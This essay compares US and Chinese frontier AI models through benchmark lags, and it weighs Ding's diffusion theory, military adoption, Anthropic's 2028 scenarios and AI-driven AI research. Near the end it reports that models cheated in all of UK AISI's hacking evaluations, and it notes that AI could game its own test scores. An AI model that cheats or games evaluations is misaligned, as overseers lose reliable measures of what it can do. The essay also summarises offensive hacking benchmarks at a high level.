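# Deployment strategy and frontier capability in national AI competition

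## What is being compared, and how large is the lead in the best models?

Countries compete in artificial intelligence (AI) in two ways. The first contest is to have companies and laboratories on their soil build the most capable models. The second is over how widely people and organizations use AI, and for what, in the economy, government offices and armed forces. A country can do well in one contest and badly in the other.

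The comparison covers the quality of models and the extent of their use. On quality, CAISI (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, gave several models tasks like rewriting a command-line tool in a different programming language. GPT-5.5, from the American company OpenAI, scored 78 percent, and V4 Pro, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, scored 44 percent. On extent of use, Richard Gray and Michael Gary's *Hedged Bets on the U.S.-China AI Race*, published by the Washington think tank CSIS, gives the example of Airbnb. The American company's customer service relies on Qwen, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, which adds both to American adoption of AI and to the reach of a Chinese model.

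A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given date. GPT-4 was a frontier model in 2023 but is now far behind. Less advanced AI is any system clearly behind the frontier at the time, from face recognition to language models several months old. Deployment means putting a system to use outside testing, whether in a company, a government office or an army. Diffusion is the spread of a technology, once invented, through a whole economy or state. Many economists and officials treat AI as a general-purpose technology, one that improves many industries and keeps getting better, as electricity did. Which country is ahead in diffusion is unclear, since the surveys that CSIS collects contradict one another. The lead in the best models is easier to measure, though the published figures initially appear to differ widely.

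### The leading country and the leading companies

A capability lead is the time by which a follower's best model trails the leader's. A follower is a country or company that is behind the leader and can copy part of what the leader has done. Among countries, the United States leads and China is the nearest follower. Every frontier model from 2023 through 2025 came from the United States, according to Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress.

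No American company has a lead like that. On Epoch's index, Google took first place from OpenAI in November 2025 with Gemini 3 Pro, and OpenAI took it back in December with GPT-5.2. If OpenAI stopped work for three months, it would lose its own lead, but the American lead might not shrink at all, because Google or Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, would probably take first place.

The size of the country's lead matters because other choices depend on it. A lead large enough to let the country dominate all rivals would be a decisive strategic advantage. A smaller lead would give it time, some of which it could use for pacing, which means deliberately slowing the development or release of frontier models to allow more time for safety work. Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic, argues that American companies can slow down only by as much as they lead China. Anthropic sells frontier models,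 so it gains commercially from measures that hold Chinese rivals back. Zilan Qian, a researcher at the institute GovAI, asked people in Washington how far ahead would be far enough, and none had a clear answer.

The lead also affects the preparation window, the time between when a capability first appears and when it becomes widely available. A developer can use that window through restricted release, which means giving a model, or its most dangerous functions, to selected users before or instead of the public.

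### What people prefer

The best-known figure comes from Arena, a website where people compare answers from two models and vote for the better one. Arena turns the votes into ratings like those of chess players. In March 2026 the top American model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was rated 1,503 and the top Chinese one, Dola-Seed 2.0 Preview, 1,464. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) concluded from this difference of 39 points, or 2.7 percent, that the gap had "effectively closed." In May 2023, GPT-4 had more than 1,300 points and the best Chinese model fewer than 1,000 (Fortune, 2026).

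The 2.7 percent figure is close to meaningless because the zero of the rating scale is arbitrary. Adding 1,000 to every rating would change the figure to 1.6 percent without changing any predicted vote. Only the difference in points matters. Under the standard chess formula, a 39-point lead means that voters would pick the American model in about 56 of 100 comparisons.

The gap in points is easier to interpret when converted into time. In February 2025 the leading American model had 1,405 points, so the top American score rose 98 points in about thirteen months. At that rate, a 39-point gap equals roughly five months of progress. This estimate is crude because it uses only two dates, but it suggests that a gap of 2.7 percent and a gap of half a year are much closer than they sound.

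Arena has weaknesses of its own. Singh and colleagues, cited by Stanford HAI, argued in 2025 that companies can test several variants of a model privately, and that training on Arena-style conversations raises scores on tests derived from Arena. Voters are also poor judges of work they cannot check. If two models both write a decent letter, voters choose by taste, even if only one of the models could find a flaw in a web browser. In February 2025, DeepSeek's R1 came within 5 points of the best American model on Arena, but on Epoch's index Chinese models stayed at least four months behind throughout the three years to the end of 2025.

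In March 2026, Anthropic, xAI, Google and OpenAI were within 22 points of one another on Arena, a smaller gap than the one between the United States and China.

### Many tests on one scale

Epoch's index combines each model's results on many benchmarks (standard sets of test questions or tasks) into one score. Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) scores 130 and GPT-5 (August 2025) scores 150. To measure the lag in time, Epoch takes the best Chinese model on a given day and finds the last day when the best American model was no better, treating scores within one point as equal. The daily lag averaged seven months from 2023 to December 2025 and ranged from four to fourteen. It was longest in May 2024, when a Chinese model first passed GPT-4.

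In a newer calculation covering 1 January to 28 May 2026, Epoch AI found that open-weight models trailed closed ones by an average of four months and 8 points. Developers of open-weight models publish the trained parameters, so anyone can run and alter the models. Nearly all the leading Chinese models are open-weight and the American frontier models are closed, so this gap is a fair but inexact proxy for the gap between the countries.

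One example of this backward-looking measure is Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model that the Beijing company Moonshot AI released on 20 April 2026. It scores 151.6 points, more than GPT-5 but less than the 153.5 of Gemini 3 Pro, which Google released on 18 November 2025. Kimi K2.6 was therefore about five months behind on its release day. The lag is smallest on that day and grows by a day every day until a better open model appears.

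The average lag of four months depends on a generous rule for deciding when an open model has caught up. Scores on Epoch's index are uncertain (the interval for Kimi K2.6 runs from 148 to 159 points), so Epoch recalculates the index many times on resampled test results. It counts an open model as having caught up if it beats the older closed model in at least 5 percent of the recalculations. If the open model's best estimate has to be higher than the closed model's, the average lag is six months.

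The gap in points gives a check on this. If the frontier gains about 15 index points a year, then

lag in months = 12 × gap in points ÷ points gained per year = 12 × 8 ÷ 15 = 6.4.

At 15 points a year, a gap of 8 points is therefore about six months, in line with the stricter rule, and six is the better summary. The estimate depends on both the rate of progress and the size of the gap. Epoch AI put the frontier's gain since September 2024 at 14 points a year, which gives 6.9 months. Their confidence interval for the gap is 7 to 11 points, which gives five and a half to nearly nine months at the 15-point rate. The frontier also moves in jumps. GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 differ by roughly 8 points, and OpenAI released them eight and a half months apart.

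The gap in ability that a lag in months represents also depends on how fast the leader is improving. Epoch AI found that the best score grew 90 percent faster after April 2024 than before. A follower that stays six months behind an accelerating leader falls further behind in ability.

### Public tests and hidden ones

In its evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, CAISI estimated a longer lag than Epoch did. DeepSeek's own results put the model level with Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were then about two months old. CAISI put it level with GPT-5, which was about eight months old, and added that the best American models tend to lead the best Chinese ones by about that much.

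CAISI's method comes from school testing. Each model *i* has an ability θᵢ and each task *j* a difficulty δⱼ, and the probability that the model solves the task is 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(θᵢ − δⱼ)). CAISI fits this formula to all the results, weighting five fields equally, to get one ability score per model. On CAISI's reporting scale, a 200-point increase multiplies the odds of success by about three. GPT-5.5 scores 1,260 and V4 Pro scores 800, so on a task that V4 Pro solves half the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93 percent of the time.

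The individual scores, in percent, show where DeepSeek and CAISI part ways:

| Test | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond (science questions) | 96 | 91 | 90 |
| OTIS-AIME-2025 (mathematics) | 100 | 92 | 97 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software repair) | 81 | 79 | 74 |
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract puzzles, semi-private set) | 79 | 63 | 46 |
| PortBench (rewriting programs, non-public) | 78 | 60 | 44 |
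| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking exercises) | 71 | 46 | 32 |

V4 Pro keeps up with Opus 4.6 on the well-known science and mathematics tests, where all the models score near the maximum, but falls far behind on the two tests with unpublished tasks. Epoch mentions the same pattern across open-weight models and thinks it plausible that their developers tune harder for public benchmarks.

DeepSeek and CAISI both have a stake in the result. DeepSeek wants customers, and CAISI is part of the US Commerce Department, whose government wants to stay ahead. CAISI chose its tests before seeing results and reproduced DeepSeek's published GPQA score to rule out a faulty setup. But outsiders cannot rerun the non-public tests, so accepting the eight-month estimate partly requires trusting CAISI.

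### Tests in one field

An average lag across many fields is a poor guide to the lag in any one of them. The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) tests hacking ability, where the lag matters to anyone who defends a network. In July 2026 the institute reported that two Chinese open-weight models, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Z.ai's GLM-5.2, performed like closed models released 4 to 7 months earlier. Through most of 2025, the lag was 6 to 10 months.

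UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* uses two kinds of test. The first is a set of 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program, and models get five attempts at each. GLM-5.2 matched the best models from four months earlier, and DeepSeek's V4 Pro matched one from five months earlier. The second is a simulated company network of about 20 machines, where a full attack takes 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. On this test, GLM-5.2 got as far as a model almost seven months older. V4 Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been at the frontier for hacking even when it was new. The "4 to 7 months" estimate therefore understates how far V4 Pro lags on long attacks. UK AISI regard the network results as weaker evidence because they come from few simulations.

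The models that GLM-5.2 matched also predate GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, which in April 2026 showed some of the largest advances in hacking ability that UK AISI had ever recorded. The institute warns that its figures do not predict whether open models will make similar advances.

Moonshot's Kimi K3, announced in July 2026, is the best test so far. Moonshot's own tables had it ahead of GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 of 35 benchmarks, according to scaling01's *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (2026), and it ranked third in the world on the index of the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis. It did worse in the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). On a benchmark of 41 real flaws in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine, Kimi K3 scored 32 percent. The leading American models averaged 76 percent, as The Decoder reported. Kimi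 K3 never managed to run code of the attacker's choice, the most serious outcome, while the best models did so on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws. In the simulated network, it reached step 17 on average, against 28.5 for the American leaders, though it completed the whole attack once in ten tries.

One model was close to the top on general tests and far from it on hard hacking tasks in the same month. The methods also show different trends. UK AISI finds that the open-weight lag in hacking is shrinking, while Epoch's estimate of the lag in general capability has risen from three months to four, and Stanford HAI finds that the open-weight gap on Arena reopened in 2025.

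### What a figure in months leaves out

Public estimates of the American lead vary widely. DeepSeek's results imply a lead of two months, while Dan Wang of the Hoover Institution, writing in The Freedom Frequency, puts it at six to nine. For general ability, six to eight months fits the evidence best, because the shorter figures depend on developers' own tests or a lenient rule for what counts as catching up. Rankings can still become outdated within weeks. Kimi K3 had fallen from third place to ninth by mid-September, as Chan and Castillo reported for the Associated Press.

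All of these figures compare models that testers can access. Leading closed laboratories do not always release their most capable models, for safety, business or competitive reasons, so Epoch warns that its estimate may be too low.

The comparison also leaves out price. At list prices, one long run in UK AISI's simulated network cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. The American model got further, but a user with simple needs might reasonably choose DeepSeek's. The price advantage is recent, or at least uneven, since CAISI found DeepSeek's 2025 models behind on cost as well as performance.

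Wang puts American computing capacity at roughly seven times China's. That lets the United States run far more copies of a model or try far more ideas for the next one. Benchmarks don't capture this advantage because they measure how well one copy of a model does a task. Qian argues that China's plentiful electricity does not make up for the gap, because the shortage is in advanced chips and memory.

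However, followers need less computing power to reach a given level. Epoch's estimates imply that DeepSeek trained V4 Pro with about a seventh of the computation used for GPT-5, which CAISI consider its equal, although Epoch label the GPT-5 figure speculative. Better methods explain some of the saving. Distillation, or training a model on the outputs of a stronger one, may explain more. In September 2026 three US security agencies accused Chinese developers of distilling American models on a large scale and without permission. Beijing rejected the charge and called distillation common industry practice. The benchmarks do not distinguish capabilities a Chinese laboratory developed itself from those it copied, so they give little guidance on how long the lag would be if American companies stopped the copying.

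## Why might spreading a technology matter more than inventing it?

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, argues that economic power depends mostly on what countries do with a technology in the decades after its invention. His book *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024) covers three industrial revolutions. In his account, the country that led the world economy after each one had spread the new technology most widely, whether or not it had invented it. If he is right, a lead of six to eight months in the best AI models would matter little.

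Ding's question is narrower than the book's title suggests. He asks how the inventions of the First Industrial Revolution gave Britain economic leadership, if technology drove its rise at all. In a podcast from the Brussels think tank ECIPE (2025), he said he was not offering a full explanation of why Britain became a great power.

### From invention to economic power

In Ding's view, a general-purpose technology also improves other technologies. In China Leadership Monitor's *CLM Insights Interview with Jeffrey Ding*, he contrasts AI with electric cars. AI is changing the electric-car industry, for example by predicting when parts will fail, but better electric cars do little for AI. He therefore doubts that China's strength in electric cars will do much for its long-run economic position.

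One country can rarely keep a general-purpose technology to itself, because the improvements come from too many places. Countries differ instead in how fast they adopt it, which Ding attributes mainly to skills. A country needs schools, courses and professional bodies that train large numbers of ordinary engineers to adapt the technology to particular businesses. Mechanics' institutes did this through evening lectures in industrial Britain, and universities later did it through computer science degrees. Such institutions ease the shortage of engineers and let the people who make the technology and those who apply it learn from each other.

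A new technology raises productivity only after firms in many industries have adapted to it, which takes decades. Computers were common in American offices long before they had a visible effect on productivity figures in the 1990s. The gain can be large even if it looks small in any one year. If a country's productivity grows one percentage point faster than a rival's for thirty years, it rises by about a third relative to the rival's. If the country is also big, it gains economic power.

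Some evidence for this comes from outside the historical cases. In his testimony to the Senate Intelligence Committee, *National security and economic competitiveness implications of AI*, Ding (2023) cited an estimate that 93 percent of the growth in total factor productivity (output per unit of labour and capital combined) in rich countries came from knowledge that originated abroad. He also cited a study by Michelle Alexopoulos, in which measures of how widely information about new products circulated tracked later productivity better than research spending and patents did. The 93 percent figure is a weak guide to the position of the United States, because most rich countries are small and would get most of their ideas from abroad in any case.

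### Leading-sector theory

Ding argues against leading-sector theory. The Foundation for American Innovation's *From Laboratory to Hegemony* quotes the political scientist Daniel Drezner's summary of the theory, which is that great powers became dominant by nearly monopolising innovation in the leading sectors. These are a period's new, fast-growing industries, such as cotton textiles or chemicals.

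Leading-sector theorists expect the gains from a new technology to arrive early, while the pioneer still has the new industry largely to itself. Ding expects them late, after a long period in which the technology seems to do little for the economy as a whole. If the gains come mainly from the early monopoly, a country should fund elite researchers and stop its inventions from leaking abroad, but if they come from adoption, training a million competent users may do more good. Leading-sector theorists also expect growth to be concentrated in a few industries, while Ding expects it across nearly all of them.

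These differences make the theories testable, at least in principle. The useful test cases are countries that dominated a new industry without spreading a general-purpose technology through the rest of the economy, such as Germany before the First World War and Japan in the 1980s.

### The United States and Germany

The United States overtook Britain in productivity, even though Germany had the better claim to scientific leadership in the late nineteenth century. German universities and company laboratories led the world in chemistry, and German firms came to make most of the world's synthetic dyes. Leading-sector theorists treat this as a textbook case of a rising power.

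Ding credits machine tools, such as powered lathes and milling machines, with raising American productivity. These tools cut metal so precisely that parts come out nearly identical and any one of them fits any copy of the product, so workers no longer have to file each piece by hand. American arms makers developed the method in the first half of the nineteenth century. Makers of sewing machines, bicycles and eventually cars then adopted it, using much the same tools and often hiring the same mechanics. The gains in national productivity came late in the century, decades after the method was first used.

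Germany had good schools too, so Ding explains the difference by the kind of education each country offered. American colleges, many of them founded with federal land grants under an 1862 law, trained a broad base of mechanical engineers and helped to standardise what they knew. Germany's strength was more in advanced research.

The pattern held even within chemistry. In *Jeffrey Ding's Technology and the Rise of Great Powers*, a review roundtable on Ding's book in *Asia Policy* (Drezner, Wei and colleagues, 2025), Xinyue Wei and Etel Solingen noted that Germany had the star chemists while the United States applied basic chemical processes across many more industries.

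The case is strong evidence that leading a glamorous industry is not enough to put a country ahead. It is weaker evidence that wide adoption put the United States ahead, because the country also had a huge internal market and abundant land, coal and ore. Those advantages made mass production worthwhile, and they may explain some of what looks like the effect of diffusion.

Ding gives a similar account of Britain in the First Industrial Revolution. Associations there connected a large class of engineers with scientists and entrepreneurs, and mechanisation spread from industry to industry.

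Japan is the counterexample to leading-sector theory in the third industrial revolution. Its firms were ahead in consumer electronics and semiconductors in the 1980s, and many Americans expected Japan to take over economic leadership, but it did not. Ding told China Leadership Monitor that Japanese industries that produced information technology kept pace with their American counterparts in productivity, but those that used it heavily fell far behind. This is probably his best evidence because it compares producers and users in the same country over the same years, which removes many of the national differences that complicate the German case.

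### China's diffusion deficit

Ding uses the term "diffusion deficit" for a country that is strong at inventing technology but weak at spreading what it or others have invented. In *Explaining China's Diffusion Deficit* (Foreign Policy Research Institute, 2024), he compares China with the Soviet Union of the 1960s, which looked formidable when judged by its research.

The measurement behind the comparison comes from Ding (2024), in *The diffusion deficit in scientific and technological power*. He took the 2020 edition of the Global Innovation Index, in which the UN's World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO) ranks countries on many indicators, and sorted the indicators into two groups. Spending on research by a country's top three firms, for example, went under innovation. Links between businesses and universities went under diffusion. He then averaged each country's rankings within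 each group:

| Average ranking, 2020 data | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Innovation capacity | 13.8 | 11.9 |
| Diffusion capacity | 47.2 | 26.9 |

Journalists often misread these averages as overall ranks. An *Economist* article of April 2025, which Mint carried, described China as the world's 14th-best innovator and 47th-best adopter, but 13.8 and 47.2 are China's average positions across many rankings. Few countries do well on everything, so one that averages 27th could still come near the top overall. The comparison with the United States is more informative, with China about two places behind on innovation and twenty behind on diffusion.

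How large China's deficit looks also depends on which indicators are used. Counting only the top three universities or firms favours a very large country, because it has more to choose from, while measures of the typical firm or school favour a rich country. Part of the deficit may therefore just reflect the fact that China is a very large middle-income country.

Ding's Senate testimony also included evidence that does not depend on the index. In 2018 more than 85 percent of American firms used cloud computing, which companies generally need to run AI at scale, and the Chinese rate was less than half that. In 2020–21 the United States had 159 universities with at least one researcher who had published at a leading AI conference, compared with 29 in China. Ding acknowledged exceptions, such as mobile payments and high-speed rail, which China had deployed quickly and on a vast scale.

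All these figures are now at least five years old. The *Economist* article ranked China 32nd for diffusion on WIPO's latest data, up fifteen places from 2020. It did not explain how it calculated that rank, which may not be comparable with Ding's average. If it is, China rose within a few years to about five places behind the American average of 2020. Such a fast rise would count slightly against the theory that the speed of diffusion depends on the slow work of building schools and professions. The surveys of AI use that CSIS collected contradict each other, so they do not settle the question.

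Ding's forecasts about Chinese innovation also have a mixed record. In the same testimony he repeated a claim, made with Helen Toner and Jenny Xiao, that Chinese language models trailed by "years, not months." On Epoch's index, a Chinese model passed GPT-4 eight months later. The error is a reason to be careful with confident claims about what China cannot do, but it does not refute the diffusion theory, which is about what happens after invention. If anything, China's fast catching-up supports his view that inventions are hard to monopolise.

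### Does the argument carry over to military power?

The *Economist* article claimed that diffusion matters more than innovation for everything "from economic growth to military power." Ding has been more careful, telling the senators that his argument had "less bearing" on the other ways AI could affect national security. He said analysts may be right to look first at who invents what when they consider prestige, control of supply chains and military power.

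A government could accept Ding's theory in full and still have good reason to want the best models early, because a country can lose a war long before any productivity gain arrives. If a rival already has a weapon that works, an excellent system of community colleges will help only in a later war.

In *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010), the political scientist Michael Horowitz of the University of Pennsylvania argues that who adopts a military innovation depends on how much money it takes and how much an armed force has to reorganise to use it well. He calls this adoption-capacity theory. Nuclear weapons were expensive but required comparatively little reorganisation, so money and technical resources were the main barrier. Aircraft carriers were expensive and also required new careers, new training and a new idea of what a fleet was for. Britain's navy pioneered the carrier, but the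 American and Japanese navies used it more effectively.

In Horowitz's theory, established powers have less of an advantage when an innovation is cheap but requires a lot of reorganisation, because their money matters less and their old habits get in the way. A poorer or newer force may adapt faster.

Ding and Allan Dafoe's *Engines of Power* (2021) connects this military debate to general-purpose technologies, using electricity as its main historical case. It argues that such technologies change armed forces broadly and after a delay, and that they favour countries whose civilian industry is already strong in them. In his testimony, Ding drew on this work to warn that an army can be first to field an advanced system and still be slow to spread it through its branches and units.

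Horowitz and Ding agree that being first is not enough. But Horowitz focuses mostly on particular innovations, whose effects can arrive within a few years, while Ding and Dafoe focus on a slow change in almost everything an armed force does. AI could have both kinds of effect. A hacking tool could matter within months even if AI takes thirty years to transform military logistics.

### Objections from other scholars

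In the *Asia Policy* roundtable, Drezner agreed that scholars had paid too much attention to leading sectors. But he complained that Ding's theory works only in hindsight, because policymakers would need to know in advance which technologies will turn out to be general-purpose. If green energy ends up in wider use than AI, a government that built its schools around AI will have prepared for the wrong technology.

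Ding replied that researchers can identify such technologies early, if imperfectly. Sergio Petralia, for example, counts how many different technical fields are represented among the patents that use a given technology's vocabulary. This answer is fairly good for AI, since few people now doubt that it has uses in many industries. It is weaker for the historical cases, because Ding chose those technologies with hindsight. A sensible observer in 1890 might have picked chemistry instead.

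Wei and Solingen worried about a related circularity. If a training system can be recognised as good only because the technology spread, then good training cannot explain the spread. Ding conceded that he does not specify which training arrangements work and that they have differed from one revolution to the next, but he said they consistently served to widen the base of engineers. A statistical chapter in his book helps with this problem by testing, across many countries, the link between software-engineering skills and the spread of computers. But that chapter covers only the middle of the argument. For the last step, from wide adoption to leadership among great powers, Ding relies on two countries that rose and a few that did not.

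David Kang, another reviewer, offered a simpler explanation for Japan, that it had too few people ever to match the total output of the United States. China has four times the American population, so it would need only a quarter of American output per person to do so. Ding answered that power depends on size and efficiency together, and that Japan came close on both. By his figures, Japan's GDP per person peaked at around 85 percent of the American level and its total GDP at 71 percent. China's total GDP is now around 65 percent of the American level.

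The two Japanese figures are inconsistent. Ding puts Japan's population at about half of America's, so if each person produced 85 percent as much, Japan's total output would be a little over 40 percent of America's. Probably one figure uses market exchange rates and the other adjusts for Japan's high prices. On the adjusted basis, Japan was much further from overtaking the United States than Ding implies, which strengthens Kang's point about size. But size still does not explain why the Japanese industries that used computers did so much worse than the ones that made them.

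Kang offers another possible explanation for Japan's economy growing by less than 1 percent a year from 1990 to 2019, which is an unwillingness to reform. Firms and officials who resist change in general will also resist reorganising around computers. In that case, slow diffusion would be partly a symptom of Japan's trouble, and more computer science degrees would not have fixed it. Kang also challenges Ding with Ding's own estimate that rising total factor productivity accounted for 78 percent of China's growth between 1978 and 2007. A country that gained that much from using its resources better does not seem chronically unable to absorb technology.

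Drezner's remaining complaints were about politics. He found no account in the book of who wins and loses when a technology spreads, and he doubted that any politician would invest for a payoff decades away. Ding accepted that there is a political problem, because support for a single industry benefits a small group who will lobby for it, while the benefits of wide adoption go to people who may not notice them. But he cited the workforce programmes in the American CHIPS and Science Act as a long-term investment that politicians had made, provided the government carries them out. He also argued that leaders can use the theory to see what to avoid, such as turning away Chinese students who would add to America's supply of AI engineers.

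Ding applies the same reasoning to American controls on chip exports, which he sees as an attempt to monopolise innovation. The history only partly supports him. Advanced chips are needed to run models as well as train them, so a shortage can also slow a rival's adoption. In *Jeffrey Ding on the Diffusion of AI Technology* (Kevin Wang, 2025), Ding himself notes that many Chinese companies would prefer Nvidia's chips for both purposes.

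### A technology that helps to improve itself

Wei and Solingen also asked whether AI might be a special case because it replaces workers quickly and could drive its own spread. Ding's reply did not address this question, though it may be the most important one for his theory.

Some self-improvement is normal for a general-purpose technology. Machine tools make better machine tools, and engineers have long used computers to design the next generation of chips. Neither kind of self-improvement removed the delay of several decades, because people still had to do most of the work of adapting each industry to the new technology.

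AI might do some of the work of adapting itself to a particular business. Ding's theory depends on a shortage of engineers who can do that work. A model that can read a company's old software, write code to connect to it and train the staff would ease the shortage. Countries with weak engineering education would benefit most, and the American advantage in skills that Ding describes would matter less.

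But the delay has other causes. A hospital that installs a capable model still has to decide who is liable for its mistakes, get its records into usable form and persuade doctors to change how they work. A better model can help with some of this, but the hospital would still have to settle the legal questions and persuade the doctors. Ding told Wang in April 2025 that the economy and the armed forces were still at a very early stage of integrating AI, and that this was normal. If these human obstacles account for most of the delay, the old pattern should roughly hold.

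Self-improvement could also make invention more valuable. If a developer kept its best model for internal use and that model sped up work on its successor, the developer's progress would accelerate in a way that followers could not copy from published models, and a lead of a few months could grow. This would weaken Ding's case against trying to monopolise a technology, which rests on how easily followers catch up. Steam, electricity and computers offer little guidance, since none of them could take over much of the research needed to improve it. Whether such a lead could become a decisive strategic advantage depends on what the best models can do for a country that weaker ones cannot.

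## What can the best models do for a country that weaker ones cannot?

The strongest case for the frontier starts from the possibility that AI helps to improve itself. It has three premises:

1. Better AI models speed up the research that produces still better models.
2. The leading country therefore improves faster than its followers, and its lead grows.
3. A large enough lead converts into military or economic dominance.

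If all three hold, a country that is months ahead today could gain a decisive strategic advantage. But each could fail separately. For example, research might speed up equally everywhere, so that no lead grows, or a large lead might bring profits and prestige but no power over a rival with nuclear weapons.

Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, describe how AI could reinforce its own progress by improving its software, then designing better chips, then helping to manufacture more of them. They oppose racing, but they take this possibility seriously because states may act on it. The Trump administration's action plan of July 2025 promised overwhelming advantages to whichever country achieved dominance in AI, but *The Myth of the AI Race*, in Foreign Affairs, argues that neither America nor China can achieve it.

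In an interview with the ChinaTalk podcast soon after DeepSeek released R1, Anthropic's Dario Amodei asked listeners to imagine future AI as a country of ten million people in a data centre, each as able as a Nobel laureate in every field. He said this AI would speed up science and the economy, analyse intelligence and control swarms of drones. Amodei expected the critical period to fall between 2026 and 2030. He conceded that China would probably catch up in chips over 10 to 15 years, so his case depends on AI becoming that powerful before then.

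### Anthropic's two scenarios for 2028

Amodei's company, Anthropic, turned this reasoning into a policy programme in *2028*, a paper dated 14 May 2026 that describes two possible futures. In one, Washington tightens its controls on chips and stops Chinese companies from distilling American models. By 2028 American models are 12 to 24 months ahead and the lead is growing. When an American laboratory makes a leap, China has nothing similar until 2029 or 2030.

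In the other scenario, the loopholes stay open and Chinese models are only a few months behind. China deploys them faster, sells cheap, adequate AI to much of the world, and uses AI-assisted hacking to break into critical infrastructure abroad.

The second future is close to the present situation, since Anthropic says today's lead is "at least several months." It mainly warns that a gap of this size will be too small once models are much more powerful.

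A simple calculation shows how much would have to change to reach the first future. If both countries progress at a steady pace,

monthly growth of the lag = 1 − (follower's pace ÷ leader's pace).

Suppose China was seven months behind the United States in May 2026. The lag would reach 12 months by the start of 2028 if Chinese developers progressed at about 75 percent of the American pace, and 24 months if they progressed at about 15 percent. Tighter controls might produce a 12-month lag, but a 24-month lag would require Chinese progress to almost stop or American progress to speed up sharply.

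Anthropic has a commercial interest in these claims. It asks the government to restrict its Chinese competitors' access to chips, to clarify that the distillation it complains of is illegal, and to promote American AI abroad. Each measure would protect its products or widen its market. It also ranks intelligence, which it sells, as the most important of four fronts of competition, ahead of domestic adoption, global distribution and political resilience. The company may still be right, but its claims need outside evidence.

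### Hacking as the clearest evidence

Hacking is the best place to look for evidence that the best models can do things for a country that weaker ones cannot, because a model that can find and exploit software flaws is useful as soon as someone runs it. Anthropic argues that if a Chinese laboratory had built Claude Mythos Preview first, Beijing would have had first access to its hacking abilities.

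UK AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports the first time a model finished the institute's 32-step simulated network attack. The exercise measures how long a model can sustain an attack without human help by counting the steps it completes. The model starts with access to the network, which a real attacker would first have to gain, and must go from exploring the network to controlling all of it. Each attempt can use up to 100 million tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes.

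In April 2026, Mythos Preview completed all 32 steps in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 steps. Claude Opus 4.6, released two months earlier, came second with an average of 16 and never finished. Mythos Preview's other seven attempts must have averaged about 18 steps, only about two more than Opus 4.6's average, so most of its advantage came from the three runs in which it got past the hard steps and finished.

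Results improved within weeks. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a newer version of Mythos Preview finished the 32-step attack in 6 of 10 attempts, and GPT-5.5 finished it in 3. The newer version also completed a second simulation, Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10 attempts, which no model had done before. UK AISI and CAISI reported that by July, four publicly released closed models had finished the 32-step attack, with the best two succeeding in 6 and 7 of 10 attempts. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* says that GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Mythos 5 nearly completed the simulation.

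Ten attempts are too few for precise comparisons. A model that succeeds half the time would finish three or fewer of ten attempts in about one of every six such tests, so the rise from 3 completions to 6 could be partly luck. The rise in the best average, from 16 steps before Mythos Preview to 28.5 in July, is less likely to be luck.

UK AISI also estimates how long a hacking task can be, in hours of expert human work, before a model's success rate drops below 80 percent. In November 2025 it thought this length was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months, and Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then beat that trend. Faster doubling makes the same lead worth more:

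ratio of task lengths = 2^(lead in months ÷ doubling time in months).

If the length of tasks that models can complete doubles every eight months, a country six months ahead can automate tasks 1.7 times as long as its follower can. If it doubles every 4.7 months, the ratio is 2.4. The estimate is unreliable for the longest tasks, because the test suite has only six tasks of eight hours or more and the newest models solve nearly all of them.

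None of these results shows that a model can break into a well-defended network. The simulation has no human defenders or defensive software, and setting off an alarm carries no penalty. Its designers also built in a route to the goal, which a real network may not have. UK AISI concludes only that Mythos Preview can attack small, weakly defended company networks once someone has given it access. The institute planned simulations with active defences but had listed no results from one on its blog by late October 2026. In July, it also reported that models had cheated in all its hacking evaluations, so some successes may not reflect the skill that testers wanted to measure.

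*Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security company Irregular, comes closer to addressing defended targets. It compares GPT-6 Astra with the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra averaged 100 percent on simulated network attacks, compared with Sol's 94, and 100 percent on finding and exploiting flaws, compared with 85. On evading detection, the skill that matters most against an alert defender, Astra scored 52 percent and Sol 51. Irregular judged that Astra could pose a meaningful risk to real systems, but the model did not succeed against fully hardened targets.

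The best models give a country an advantage in attacking weakly defended networks, which in a conflict could include those of hospitals or water companies. There is much less published evidence that they give an advantage against the networks intelligence services most want to enter.

### Do AI models speed up AI research?

Anthropic says frontier models increasingly do AI research themselves and will help build their successors, but its paper does not measure the effect. Rendall and colleagues write that AI engineers' heavy reliance on coding agents, models that write and run software with little supervision, is "arguably" an early stage of self-reinforcement. Foreign Affairs' *How AI Innovation Becomes Geopolitical Power* (2026) describes systems that generate hypotheses, run experiments and write up the results with little human help. It also notes that AI does best when a machine can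 check the answer.

AI research partly meets that condition. A computer can check whether a change to a model's training raises its test scores. But a system that judges its own research by test scores can do well by gaming them, and the cheating that AISI found makes this a practical worry. A computer also can't easily check whether a research question is worth studying.

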